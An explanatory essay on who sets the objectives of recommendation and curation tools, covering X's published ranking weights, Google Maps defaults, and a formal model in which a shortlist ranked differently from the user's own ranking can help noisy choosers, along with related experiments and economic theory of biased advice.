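# Who sets the objective of algorithmic curation tools that shape user choices

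## What a curation tool optimises and who can set it

Algorithmic curation is the use of software to pick a few options out of many, or to rank them, for a person who then chooses. Search engines, social media feeds, film recommendations, shopping sites, route planners and the alerts that medical software shows doctors all do this. Today's recommendation systems descend from the "collaborative filtering" programs of the 1990s, which look for patterns such as "people who liked this also liked that", and the need for them has grown with the amount of material to sift. Every such tool needs a rule for what goes to the top. This rule is its objective, which may be predicted clicks, expected sales, minutes saved or a safety score. The tool's users rarely write the rule and often cannot see it.

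### Narrowing the options, leaving the choice

*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "curator" for software that narrows a large set of items to a small one, from which a person picks her favourite. Its everyday example is Google Maps, which gives a driver a handful of routes to choose from. A driverless taxi also plans a route to the destination it is given, but then drives that route itself. In a Waymo car, a coloured line on a screen shows the passenger the planned route without offering alternatives, and the car may leave that route, for instance to avoid a busy intersection.

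Leaving the last step to a person is useful because she may know things the software has no data on. Li and Zhu (2024), in *Balancing Optimality and Diversity*, write the appeal of a plan A to the person deciding as ℓ(A) = Y(A) + U(A), where Y is the part the software can estimate from its data and U is everything else. In police districting, Y might be how evenly a plan spreads the workload. A plan with an excellent Y can still cut patrols off from a highway or split an old neighbourhood, and the official in charge will reject it. Li and Zhu therefore want the software to offer several plans that all have a high Y and are likely to differ in U. They tried this on Atlanta, assigning 78 geographic units to six patrol zones, and one of the resulting plans resembled the one the police department adopted. They had no data on what the officials preferred, so the case shows little more than that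 the method runs on a real problem.

The last step is also a weaker form of control than it looks. Nobody can pick an option that never reached the screen.

This matters more in a feed than on a map. A driver tells the app where she is going, which is most of what she wants, and she can compare two or three routes by their arrival times. Someone who opens a feed usually hasn't asked for anything in particular, so the software has to infer what she wants. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the code that the social network X published in August 2026, each request gathers a few thousand candidate posts, of which 50 survive the scoring and 35 appear. The user chooses among those by scrolling, stopping, replying or leaving, and her recent behaviour then helps determine which posts the system retrieves next.

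### How an objective gets into software

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes four steps that most large recommenders share. First, moderation removes items that break the platform's policies. A fast, crude filter then reduces what is left, sometimes billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A ranking model gives each candidate a score. A last pass compares the top items with one another, for example to stop one topic from filling the page. Someone's idea of a good result can shape any of these steps.

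It enters earliest in the target, which is what engineers train the model to predict. YouTube at first relied heavily on whether people clicked on a video. Around 2011 and 2012 it moved to how long they watched, as Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) recount in *Agentic AI*. A model trained to predict clicks will rank the same videos differently from one trained to predict watch time, even when both predict accurately.

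A curation tool usually has many targets, so its ranking depends on how they are weighted. The ranking model estimates the probability that a user will click, like, reply and so on. The system multiplies each estimate by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose a feed uses only the probability that the reader clicks on a post and the probability that she would call it worth her time if asked afterwards. Post A is furious and has a headline that hides the point. Post B explains a change to the local bus timetable. The model gives A a click probability of 0.30 and a satisfaction probability of 0.20, and gives B 0.10 and 0.60. Clicks have a weight of 1.

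| Weight on satisfaction | Score of post A | Score of post B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.35 | 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.25 | A |
| 1 | 0.30 + 1 × 0.20 = 0.50 | 0.10 + 1 × 0.60 = 0.70 | B |

The two posts tie when the weight on satisfaction is 0.5. Changing that weight, a single number in a settings file, reverses their order between the rows of the table, while the model, the data and the reader's tastes stay the same.

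Real weights are sometimes public. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, lists those in X's August release: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, about 4 for a follow, about 5 for a reply and about 20 for copying the link to a post. These weights multiply predicted probabilities, and according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5* they also make up for how rare some actions are. They therefore don't show that X values a copied link forty times as much as a like, although Hutchinson's article interprets them that way. If a user has a 4% chance of liking a post and a 0.1% chance of copying its link, both terms add 0.02 to the score. The weights also change quickly. According to the commentator Mick in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by early December 2026 the weight for a like was 0.708, and the penalty for a predicted "not interested" had grown from 43.2 in August to 55.72.

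The tool applies business rules after calculating the sum. In the August code, posts from accounts that the user does not follow keep 75% of their score. An author's second post in the same batch keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. The software that places advertisements can then reorder ordinary posts so that each ad sits next to suitable material. Other rules exclude items entirely, so those items have no score. To comply with Brazilian electoral law, a filter in X's code removes certain posts from recommendations during the country's 2026 elections.

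A default setting can shape users' choices without a ranking model. In 2021 Google announced that Maps would start drivers on the route with the lowest estimated carbon emissions whenever it took about as long as the fastest one, unless they opted out. According to NDTV (2021), a Google director told reporters that around half of trips had such a route, with little or no increase in travel time. Google's help page still describes the setting, "Prefer fuel-efficient routes", which makes Maps consider fuel use along with traffic, road conditions and the simplicity of the route. Drivers who switch it off get the fastest route. Tom's Guide's *Google Maps actually defaults to the slowest route now* argues that the trade-off suits commuters and delivery drivers badly, and explains how to turn the setting off. Many people never change a default. Gamba and colleagues cite research on robo-advisors,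 which are automated investment services, in which customers who had earlier kept all their money in shares stayed at the service's default of 50%.

### What counts as the user's own objective

A curator is misaligned if its ranking of the options differs from the user's true ranking. This definition does not specify what the true ranking is, and there are at least three candidates.

One possible objective is whatever the user chooses in the moment. Platforms record billions of these choices as clicks and minutes spent, and economists call them revealed preferences. But behaviour has many causes, and a person can spend an hour on videos that she later regrets watching. *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), a note from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarises an article by Thorburn, Stray and Bengani, which argues that observing people's choices cannot reveal what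 they want or what is best for them. Averaging makes the problem worse. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) criticises popularity scores and ratings for blending the choices of people with different tastes in different situations. It proposes that a travel recommender should sometimes make no suggestion, or a cautious one, when it cannot tell whether the suggestion would leave the traveller better off.

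A curation tool could also optimise for what its user would endorse on reflection. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023), a mathematical study of ranking formulas, defines an item's "true value" this way, as opposed to an immediate, automatic preference. This value is hard to measure because someone has to ask the user, and she may want her news feed to be accurate, varied, calm and entertaining all at once. A designer would need to know how people weigh such values against one another to turn them into weights, but *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) notes that little is known about this.

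The remaining candidate for the objective is what makes the user's life go better, whether or not she chooses or endorses it. Stray and colleagues give a hard case. Suppose a user asks for dieting videos, the platform can infer that she has an eating disorder, and research indicates that such videos lead to bad outcomes for people with that illness. Is it reasonable, or even obligatory, for the platform to withhold them? Asking her to reflect may not help, because a person with an eating disorder can sincerely endorse the diet. A platform that withholds the videos is acting on its own judgement of her good, so it needs to be right about both the diagnosis and the research.

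### Why a curator's ranking differs from the user's

A curation tool's ranking can deliberately differ from the user's in order to help her. Song and colleagues study a "noisy" user, who has a true ranking of the options but sometimes misjudges them when she chooses. A shortlist that leaves out a slightly worse option she might pick by mistake can work better for her than one that mirrors her own ranking.

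It can also come from a conflict of interest, where whoever sets the objective gains from choices that are worse for the user. Some robo-advisors earn money from funds run by affiliated companies, and from holding customers' spare cash in accounts that pay less than the market rate. A portfolio with more of these products may suit the firm better than the customer.

Or the curator's designers may simply have measured the wrong thing. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that people reply to posts because they are angry, click in order to find out more, and watch addictive videos out of temptation. "Engagement", the usual name for such behaviour, carries some information about what people value and a good deal about other things. *Choosing the Right Weights* splits the mixture up. For an item i, the predicted engagement is

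y(i) = v(i) + b(i) + ξ(i) + e(i)

where v is the item's true value to the user and b is her bias towards engaging with it regardless of that value. The term ξ is random error from having limited data, and e is the effort that the item's producer puts into coaxing people to engage. There is a separate y for each kind of behaviour, so the platform can put more weight on behaviours in which v is a large share of the total. Nobody at the platform need intend any harm for the ranking to go wrong. The term e does let in somebody else's interest, though, since a producer gains by coming first.

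These causes are hard to tell apart from outside. Gamba and colleagues give two explanations for YouTube's move to watch time. One is that clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, so watch time was a better measure of what viewers found worthwhile. The other is that longer sessions meant more advertising. The change may have both repaired a faulty measure and deepened a conflict of interest, and the ranking alone would look the same whichever explanation was right.

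Google's low-carbon routes don't clearly fit any of the three causes. The driver saves some fuel and perhaps loses a minute, but much of the benefit goes to other people. CBS News' *Google maps to offer "eco-friendly" navigation options* tied the feature to the company's stated commitment to reduce humanity's carbon emissions. Whether the feature works against the driver depends on whether she shares that aim.

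### Who can set the objective

The operator most often sets a curation tool's objective, and within the operator a fairly small group makes the choice. Stray and colleagues report, drawing on the experience of co-authors who work on large recommenders, that product teams typically choose the metrics. The owner can redirect or replace the team, so a sale of the company can change what users see even if the users stay the same.

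A third party can pay to change what a curation tool does. People installed the browser extension Adblock Plus to block advertising. In 2011 its maker, Eyeo, began to let "non-intrusive" advertisements through by default and charged larger advertisers for a place on the list of exceptions. Publishers and advertisers went to court in Germany over ad blocking, and the courts held both the blocking and the fees lawful.

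States mostly act by requiring or forbidding some of what curation tools do, as Brazil's electoral law does in X's code. They also sometimes drop proposed rules. In 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission withdrew a proposal to extend its conflict-of-interest rules to investment advisers' algorithms, after the industry opposed it.

Outside researchers have less power, but they can change how a feed is ordered without the operator's help. A team led from Stanford University compared the feeds of 715 X users with the values those users reported in a survey. X was more likely to amplify posts into a user's recommended feed if they conflicted with the user's values, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). The team then built a browser extension that reorders a user's feed by the values the user states.

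Users can set an objective too. The ad blocker uBlock Origin lets people choose which community-written filter lists to apply and add their own rules. But the extension can only do what the browser allows. In a redesign announced in 2019, Google replaced the Chrome interface that such extensions used with a more restrictive one. uBlock Origin still works fully on Firefox, which kept the old interface.

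Because so many parties can be involved, it helps to ask of any curation tool who set its objective, how they built it in, what it did to the people using it, and who could inspect or change it. Answering one of these questions seldom answers the others. Code shows how an objective works, but usually not who wanted it. Effects on users are the hardest to establish, because that takes a comparison with what the same people would have chosen without the tool, or with a different one. Being able to inspect a tool is also different from being able to change it. A driver can switch off fuel-efficient routing without ever seeing Google's formula, while anyone can look up the weight of a like in X's published code but nobody outside the company can alter it. Even published code can be incomplete. Mick, who reads each release, could not confirm whether one new penalty in the December code was live,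 because the last switch that controls it is missing from the public files.

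## A model in which a differently ranked shortlist helps the user

Song and colleagues prove that a curator sometimes helps a user more if its ranking of the options differs from her true ranking. They start with a driver, Alice, who is choosing among three routes, of which only the first is any good to her. On her own, she picks it 90% of the time and mistakes the second route for the best the other 10%. An app that suggests two routes and shares her true ranking would offer the first and second, so she would be as likely to choose wrongly as before. If the app instead ranked the third route above the second, it would offer the first and third. Alice never confuses those two, so she would always choose the first.

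The example is convenient because Alice makes only one kind of mistake and gets no value from a second-best route. Most of the paper is about what happens when users make every kind of mistake, when the other options also have some value, and when a single curator serves people who want different things.

### How the model describes mistakes

The curator shows k items out of m, and the user takes one. Each has a true ranking but acts on a ranking drawn at random from a distribution centred on it. The curator shows the top k items in its draw, and the user picks whichever of those stands highest in hers. Noise is the scatter of these draws around the true rankings, and it is separate from misalignment. A designer can change the curator's true ranking by training it towards a different objective, and its noise by adjusting the "temperature", the setting that controls how random a generative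 model's output is.

For the scatter, the paper mostly uses a formula that Colin Mallows published in 1957. The probability of drawing a ranking π is

P(π) = exp(−φ · d(π*, π)) / Z

where π* is the true ranking and d counts the pairs of items that π puts in the opposite order from π*. Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter φ is the accuracy. At φ = 0 all rankings would be equally likely, and as φ grows the true ranking takes almost all the probability. With an accuracy of 1, each further pair in the wrong order makes a ranking about 0.37 times as likely.

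Suppose there are three items, numbered in the user's true order, and her accuracy is 1. She draws one of six possible rankings, which determines what she picks from any list.

| Ranking she draws | Pairs in the wrong order | Probability | Pick from all three | Pick from 1 and 2 | Pick from 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 48.6% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 17.9% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
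| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 17.9% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 6.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 6.6% | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 2.4% | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The rows in which she picks item 1, her favourite, add up to 66.5% when she chooses alone, 73.1% when she sees items 1 and 2, and 84.4% when she sees items 1 and 3. A noiseless curator with her own ranking would show her items 1 and 2. If it swapped her second and third choices, it would show her items 1 and 3 instead, and her chance of finding her favourite would be 11.3 percentage points higher.

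The whole difference comes from two rows. When she draws 2, 1, 3, she picks her favourite, item 1, if it is paired with item 3 but not if it is paired with item 2. When she draws 3, 1, 2, the reverse is true. The first ranking is more common because it has only one pair in the wrong order, so item 3 is safer to pair with item 1.

### Why the best companion is one she can easily reject

The same reasoning works for any number of items. If two curators are identical except that one ranks item i above item j, as the user does, and the other swaps them, the second will sometimes show j where the first would have shown i. Because the user ranks j below i, each of the other items on that list is then more likely to be chosen. The swap therefore makes the user less likely to choose i and more likely to choose each of the other items, including j.

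Theorem 1 follows from this. If i and j are both worthless to the user, she gains, because the swap moves probability from a worthless item to all the others, some of which she values. If i is her favourite, she loses, because the swap moves probability from the best item to worse ones. The proof requires only that a ranking becomes less likely when two of its items are switched into the wrong order, and that the items' names make no difference, so it does not depend on Mallows' formula.

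Theorem 2 applies this to what Song and colleagues call top-item recovery, where only the user's favourite has any value, as when an employer is looking for the one most suitable candidate. The best curator for such a user ranks her favourite first and everything else in the reverse of her order. The worst curator ranks her second choice first, continues in her order, and puts her favourite last.

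Counting agreements with the user is therefore a poor way to judge a curator. Ten items form 45 pairs. The best curator orders 36 of them differently from the user, and the worst does so for only the 9 that include her favourite.

### When the second choice is worth having

Top-item recovery is an extreme case. Someone choosing a film for the evening would usually be fairly happy with her second choice. Suppose the three items are worth 1, 0.8 and 0 to the user, and her accuracy is still 1. Choosing alone, she gets an expected value of 0.861. The aligned shortlist of items 1 and 2 raises this to 0.946, because she gets a good item even when she chooses wrongly. The misaligned shortlist of items 1 and 3 lowers it to 0.844, so she would be better off without the tool. She still finds her favourite more often with this shortlist than with the aligned one, but a wrong choice leaves her with an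 item worth nothing to her.

Whether the misaligned shortlist helps the user depends on the value of the second item. If that item is worth less than 0.42, the misaligned shortlist is better for the user than either an aligned shortlist or no tool. Between 0.42 and 0.73, the aligned shortlist is better, but the misaligned one still beats having no tool. Above 0.73, the misaligned shortlist leaves the user worse off than having no tool.

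Lemma 2 gives a general condition for shortlists of two. The user does worse with the curator that swaps i and j than with the aligned one if

v₁ − vᵢ ≤ (vᵢ − vⱼ) · exp(−φΔ) / (1 − exp(−φΔ))

where v₁ is the value of her favourite, φ is her accuracy and Δ = j − i is the number of places between the two items. As Song and colleagues print it, in the conference version and in the longer one of November 2025, the right-hand side has Δ where the formula above has vᵢ − vⱼ. Their proof gives the difference in value, and the printed form cannot be right. It would imply that a user with an accuracy of 1 and values of 0.5, 0 and 0 loses when the curator swaps her two worthless items, and Theorem 1 proves that she gains.

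The condition holds when item i is nearly as good as the favourite, which makes the left-hand side small. In the example with values 1, 0.8 and 0, the left-hand side is 0.2 and the right-hand side is 0.47. The condition also holds when the user's choices are very noisy, provided that i is worth more than j, because the fraction on the right grows without limit as φ approaches zero. A user who picks almost at random from the shortlist gets roughly the average value of its items, so she wants every item to be good.

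Lemma 3 gives a condition for the opposite result. The swap helps if some item i′, which the user ranks above i, is valuable enough:

vᵢ′ / vᵢ ≥ [Σ ψ(r)] / [Σ′ ψ(r) · exp(−φ(j − r + 1))] · 1 / (1 − exp(−φ(j − i + 1)))

Here ψ(r) is how much more often the aligned curator shows the pair {i, r} than the pair {j, r}. The first sum covers every item r except i and j, and the second covers only the items from the user's favourite down to i′. The swap helps if the shortlist usually contains something far better than i, and if the user can tell that item from j more easily than from i. The paper's example has four items worth 100, 2, 1 and 1, with the second and third swapped. The favourite is worth 50 times as much as the second item, and 32 times would be enough to meet the condition. The condition is much stricter than necessary, since in the three-item example it would require the favourite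 to be worth 23 times as much as the second item, when 2.4 times is enough for the swap to help.

Neither lemma settles the many cases that fall between them. Song and colleagues simulated a user with ten items and two curators, one aligned with her and one that reverses the order of her bottom five. Which curator serves her better depends on how accurate she and the curators are. At some settings she does better alone than with either, because a curator that is too noisy often leaves out what she wants.

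The results also depend on what kind of mistakes people make. In the Mallows model a mistake depends on how far apart two items are in the ranking and not on how much they are worth. In the example with values 100, 2, 1 and 1, the user prefers the item worth 2 to the one worth 100 in 27% of her draws, which is hard to believe of anyone. The paper also treats the Plackett–Luce model, in which the user sees each item's value with some random error added. She then rarely confuses items of very different value. If a shortlist contains her favourite and an item worth d less, her expected loss is

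d / (1 + exp(d/β))

where β is the size of the random error. This loss is greatest when d is about 1.28 times β. A companion that is nearly as good costs her little when she picks it by mistake, and one that is far worse hardly ever fools her. The companions in between do the damage.

In this model, a misaligned shortlist can help the user more than an aligned one. With the values still at 1, 0.8 and 0 and β set to 0.2, she picks item 1 over item 2 in 73.1% of cases, as under the Mallows model, but picks item 1 over item 3 in 99.3% of cases instead of 84.4%. Her expected value is 0.942 alone, 0.946 with the aligned shortlist and 0.993 with the misaligned one. The misaligned shortlist was worse than no tool under the Mallows model but is now clearly the best of the three, although the items are worth the same and she confuses the top two equally often. Whether a misaligned shortlist helps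 a real person therefore depends on how often she mistakes a bad option for a good one, and only data on people's choices could show that.

Theorem 1 is also weaker under the Plackett–Luce model. Two items of equal value are equally easy to reject under this model, so swapping two worthless items makes no difference.

### One curator for many users

Because personalisation is imperfect, one curator often serves many people, and the second half of the paper sorts them into types with different true rankings. A designer might want to maximise total welfare, which is the sum of each type's expected value, weighted by its share of the population. Or she might want uplift, which requires every type to do better with the tool than alone.

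By Theorem 3, the curator that produces the highest total welfare has no noise. A noisy curator shows different shortlists at different times, and the welfare it produces is an average over those shortlists. That average cannot exceed the welfare from the best shortlist, so always showing the best one does at least as well. But if a curator ranks items badly, for example by putting two items first that only 1% of people want, some randomness would help the other 99%.

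Finding the best shortlist is NP-hard, meaning that no known method finds it quickly in every large case. The proof starts from an old puzzle, which is to find k points in a network with no direct link between any two of them. Each point becomes a type of user with her own favourite item. Users whose points are linked easily mistake each other's favourites for their own, while other users rarely do. The best shortlist of k items would contain k favourites that are rarely confused, and the corresponding points would solve the puzzle. At modest sizes the difficulty is mostly theoretical. Standard optimisation methods found the best curator for 20 items and 720 types of user in under three minutes. A feed that picks from a few thousand posts at every request is a much larger problem.

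Maximizing total welfare can harm a minority. If 99% of users want one set of items and 1% want completely different ones, the curator with the highest total welfare serves the 99%. The other 1% never see what they want, though they would sometimes have found it without the tool.

Some randomness in the curator's ranking can fix this. The proof uses an example with three types of user, each with a different favourite, and a shortlist of two items. All the users are so noisy that they would pick almost at random if they chose alone. A noiseless curator shows the same two items every time, so at least one type never sees her favourite and gets nothing. If the curator instead ranks the three favourites first with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, even the third type sees her favourite at least one time in eight, and picks it from the shortlist at least half the time. Her chance of getting it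 is at least 1/16, which is better than if she chose alone from more than 16 items.

Song and colleagues expect a little noise to help users a lot. When an unusual item appears now and then, the people who love it gain a lot, and the rest can see that it isn't for them and ignore it. This argument assumes that users judge items fairly accurately, which the users in the example above do not.

If the shortlist is long enough, the curator may not need noise. In top-item recovery, a list of every item that is some user's favourite, and no others, achieves uplift as long as at least one item is nobody's favourite (Lemma 8). Such a list removes only worthless options and keeps each user's favourite. When tastes differ too much for the length of the list, uplift may be impossible, and deciding whether any curator can achieve it is NP-hard in general.

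Pairing a user's favourite with an item she will easily reject is more useful here than it was for a single user, because one group's favourite can be the item the other group easily rejects. Imagine a film site that can show two suggestions and whose users are either horror fans or comedy fans. If it shows the best horror film and the best comedy, each user sees her favourite next to a film she will hardly ever choose by mistake.

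Li and Zhu also want variety on the shortlist, but for nearly the opposite reason. They worry about what the software doesn't know, and assume that the person always picks the best option she sees, so an extra option can only help her. Each added option soon helps very little, because the gain from variety grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of options. In Song and colleagues' model, an extra option can hurt her because she may pick it by mistake. A designer using either result needs to know whether the software or the person is the worse judge of the options.

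### What uplift costs

Song and colleagues studied how the two goals conflict when users have real tastes, using a survey in which about 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. They kept five kinds and treated each of the 120 possible rankings as a type of user. The curator had to make a menu of three. A user's favourite was worth 4 to her, and the others 3, 2, 1 and 0. Such a survey cannot distinguish people with different tastes from people who answered carelessly, and the researchers knew of no dataset that can. They took every answer as true and then added simulated errors from the Mallows model.

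The comparison covered three menus at different levels of user accuracy. One gave the highest total welfare, one followed the most common ranking, and one left the most people better off than if they had chosen from all five kinds.

At most levels of accuracy, the menu with the highest total welfare helped substantially fewer people than the other two. The menu that followed the most common ranking did fairly well on both total welfare and the number of people helped. The paper calls this the majority ranking, but only 126 people, or 2.5%, held it, and it takes the 33 most common rankings to cover half the participants. Only ten menus of three were possible, so this menu's good result may be due more to those particular kinds of sushi than to any general merit in following the largest group.

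Beyond a certain level of user accuracy, all three menus helped fewer people as accuracy rose. This has to happen eventually, because a person who never makes a mistake already gets her favourite from the full list, and no menu can improve on that. The study was not designed to test the claim that misaligned shortlists help. It compares menus for a whole population and assumes that a second choice is always worth three-quarters of a first.

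A separate simulation measured how much requiring uplift reduced welfare. It had six items, and users disagreed only about the order of their top three. Each user valued the items at 1, 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0 and 0, from first choice to last. The loss was greatest when most people shared the same ranking and users had an accuracy of about 1. The best curator achieved a welfare of 0.989 without the requirement and 0.954 with it, a loss of about 3.5%. That seems a small loss for leaving nobody worse off, though the figure depends on the values the authors chose.

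### What the helpful curator has to know and want

In every case where misalignment helps the user, the curator still ranks her favourite first, or at least ranks the most valuable items as she does, and they disagree about items she doesn't much want. A conflict of interest usually concerns the top of the list. For example, a shop with a high margin on her second choice wants her to buy that instead of her first. Theorem 1 proves that moving her favourite down makes her worse off. The model also has no adviser who slants advice for its own gain, as advisers in economic theory do. It therefore doesn't support a platform that defends a self-serving ranking by arguing that misalignment can be good for users.

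Such a platform could use the same arithmetic to its own advantage. In the three-item example, a seller who earns money only on item 2 could leave out item 1 and show items 2 and 3. The user would then buy item 2 in 73.1% of cases, compared with 26.9% if she saw items 1 and 2. Users are more likely to choose an item when the alternative is easy to reject, and whoever sets the objective decides which item gets that advantage.

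The helpful curator also needs to know a great deal. In the three-item example, it knows for certain which item is the user's favourite, so it could show her that item alone and she would get it every time. The model rules this out by fixing the length of the list in advance. Real tools show several options mainly because they cannot reliably predict what the person wants, and a tool that cannot predict her first choice is unlikely to predict which of the others she would find easiest to reject. The objection is weaker when there are many types of user, because the curator then needs to know only which tastes exist and how common they are. The paper assumes that the curator knows this perfectly, but acknowledges that in practice this is almost certainly not so.

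They advise designers to worry less about alignment where people know their own preferences poorly, but Lemma 2 suggests the opposite for the people who know them worst. The three-item example in the table below gives an idea of where the advice holds. Item 1 is worth 1 and item 3 is worth 0.

| User's accuracy | Finds her favourite alone | Gain in finding it from showing 1 and 3 instead of 1 and 2 | Misaligned list is better only if item 2 is worth less than |
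|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36.7% | 1.7 points | 0.03 |
| 1 | 66.5% | 11.3 points | 0.42 |
| 3 | 95.0% | 4.3 points | 0.90 |

A very accurate user gains little from the misaligned list because she seldom makes mistakes. A very noisy user gains little at best, because she can't reliably reject even the worst item, and she loses if her second choice is worth more than about 3% of her first. The benefit is largest for users in between, so the advice only suits people who usually recognise what they want.

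Song and colleagues also suggest that users might sometimes want to reduce personalisation, for instance by deleting cookies or browsing in incognito mode. This would make a curator less aligned, but probably not in the way that helps. The helpful curator puts the user's favourite first and her near-favourites last. A curator without data about the user will tend to show what most people like, and may leave her favourite off the list. They also suggest that a tool should use a lower temperature where opinions are more diverse. That looks like a slip, since they found that noise can help when users want different things.

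Several simplifications make it hard to apply the numbers to a real product. The model treats the shortlist as an unordered set, although people tend to favour whatever comes first. When they do, a curator that puts the user's favourite on top helps more than the model predicts, and one that puts something else there does more harm. The model also assumes that all users are equally picky, so an item's value to a user depends only on where that user ranks it. If some users would be happy with anything while others want one particular item, the curator that produces the highest total welfare would put the picky users first.

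### Experiments with shortlists

The users in all of these results are simulated. Several teams have tested shortlists on real people, mostly in tasks with a right answer. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) had 2,751 people sort photographs into 16 categories. A classifier with 84.8% accuracy scored the categories, and the shortlist contained those that scored above a cut-off. The researchers set the cut-off with conformal prediction, which uses a sample of labelled photographs to control how often the right answer is on the list. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time. When a shorter and a longer list both contained the right answer, people did better with the shorter one, except on very easy photographs.

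The researchers also tried a version with an extra option, "Other", which let people overrule the shortlist if they thought the answer was missing. People were less accurate on average with this option, across all the cut-offs that performed competitively. This supports the premise that taking options away can help a person who makes mistakes.

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a series of decisions. In its game, 1,600 people fought a wildfire on a grid of 100 squares by choosing which burning square to put out next. An AI agent scored the burning squares, and players who had its help could choose only among those that scored close to the best one. With the best cutoff, these players earned 29.65% more reward than people who played without help. They also did 2.31% better than the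 agent alone, although the agent easily beat unaided people. The players evidently noticed something about the position that the agent's scores did not reflect.

Neither experiment tests whether a misaligned shortlist is better than an aligned one. In both, the shortlist consists of the options the software rates most highly. If the software and the person tend to confuse the same things, these are also the options she would find hardest to tell apart, which is the opposite of a shortlist containing a favourite and options she can easily reject. Both experiments also used questions with factual answers, such as which object a picture shows or whether a square burns, so participants did not have to discover their own preferences.

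A forced shortlist can also harm someone who would have been right without it. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, designed shortlists that keep the frequency of such cases below a limit the designer chooses. Using data from two studies with human participants, they found a trade-off between average accuracy and this harm. The trade-off resembles the conflict between total welfare and uplift. However, they counted harm in individual decisions, while uplift concerns how each type of user does on average.

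Theory from outside this group gives further reason to study the user before designing the list. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes several ways people might use a shortlist, including ruling out everything else and picking from the list at random. Someone who did this would want the list with the highest average value, which is the aligned one. In *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users*, Dieckow and Murena (2026) study an assistant that suggests actions to a fallible user who may refuse them. They show that suggesting only the best action for the task can leave the user worse off than no help, so the assistant has to estimate what she will accept and what she will do if she refuses.

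*The Choice Overload Effect in Online Recommender Systems* reports a field experiment with 1.6 million consumers on a retail platform. As the number of recommended products grew, people first became more likely to buy one of them and then less likely, which is consistent with the idea that extra options can make choosing harder. But a purchase is the shop's measure of success, and it doesn't show whether the buyer chose well.

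Psychologists have studied more directly how a third option affects a choice between two others. In the Mallows and Plackett–Luce models, an unwanted item affects the choice only by being picked by mistake. Its presence may also change how people judge the other two items. According to *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making*, some researchers have reported that people pick the better of two options less often as the value of a third, the "distractor", rises. One explanation is that the brain represents each value relative to the total on offer, so a valuable distractor makes the other two look more alike. If so, a low-value third item would help the user even more than the models predict.

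The evidence is mixed, though. *Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making* repeated a 2014 experiment in which more valuable distractors had made people more accurate, and found that they made its 31 participants less accurate. *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative* cites studies with effects in both directions, and *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making* notes little consensus on whether a distractor makes decisions better or worse. In the repeated experiment, the distractor also became unavailable after a tenth of a second, so participants could not choose it, unlike an item on a shortlist.

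Researchers could test this directly by asking people to rank a set of options at leisure and later having them choose quickly from shortlists. Each shortlist would pair a person's favourite with either its closest rival or something they ranked near the bottom. Researchers would also have to ask each person more than once, to separate tastes from mistakes. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

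## Biased advice in economic theory and in tests of AI shopping agents

The shortlist model assumes a curator that gains nothing from the user's choice, but a shop may earn more on one laptop than on another, and its customers usually know it. Economists have modelled this situation since the early 1980s, mostly with a human adviser instead of a ranking. The user can discount the advice, and the adviser knows she will, so how much information he can convey depends on how biased she thinks he is.

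### How much a biased adviser can say

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, study a well-informed adviser who sends a message to a decision-maker, whose choice then affects them both. They prove that an adviser whose interests differ from the decision-maker's will not pass on exactly what he knows. At most he reveals which of several ranges his information falls in.

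In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) works through the simplest case. Suppose a customer needs an amount θ of insurance cover, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Her broker knows θ, but she does not. If she buys an amount a, her loss is (a − θ)². The broker's commission makes him want her to buy slightly more than she needs, so his loss is (a − θ − b)², where b is his bias.

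The broker cannot credibly report an exact figure. If she believed whatever he told her, he would report θ + b. She knows b, so she would subtract it, and he would then add more. But she may be able to believe a vague statement. If he can only choose between "a little", "a moderate amount" and "a lot", exaggerating moves her purchase by a whole step, which may be further than he wants.

For these messages to be credible, a broker whose client's need lies exactly on the border between two ranges must be indifferent between them. The borders t must therefore satisfy

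tₙ₊₁ = 2tₙ − tₙ₋₁ + 4b

which makes each range 4b longer than the one below it. N ranges fit between 0 and 1 only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. With a bias of 0.05, that expression is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the broker has at most three distinguishable messages. They cover needs from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1. "A little" is fairly precise, because it goes against his interest, while "a lot" covers more than half the scale. At a bias of 0.25 or more, not even two ranges fit, and nothing he says carries any information.

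Her suspicion leaves her worse off than trust would. With the three messages, her average loss is 0.016, compared with 0.083 without advice. If she let the broker buy for her, or naively believed him, he would overshoot by 0.05 every time and her loss would be only 0.0025. Even at a bias of 0.25, her loss from letting him decide would be 0.0625, less than the 0.083 she loses if she decides herself and learns nothing from him. The result assumes that she knows the exact size of the bias, and in this example she would be better off not knowing about a small bias.

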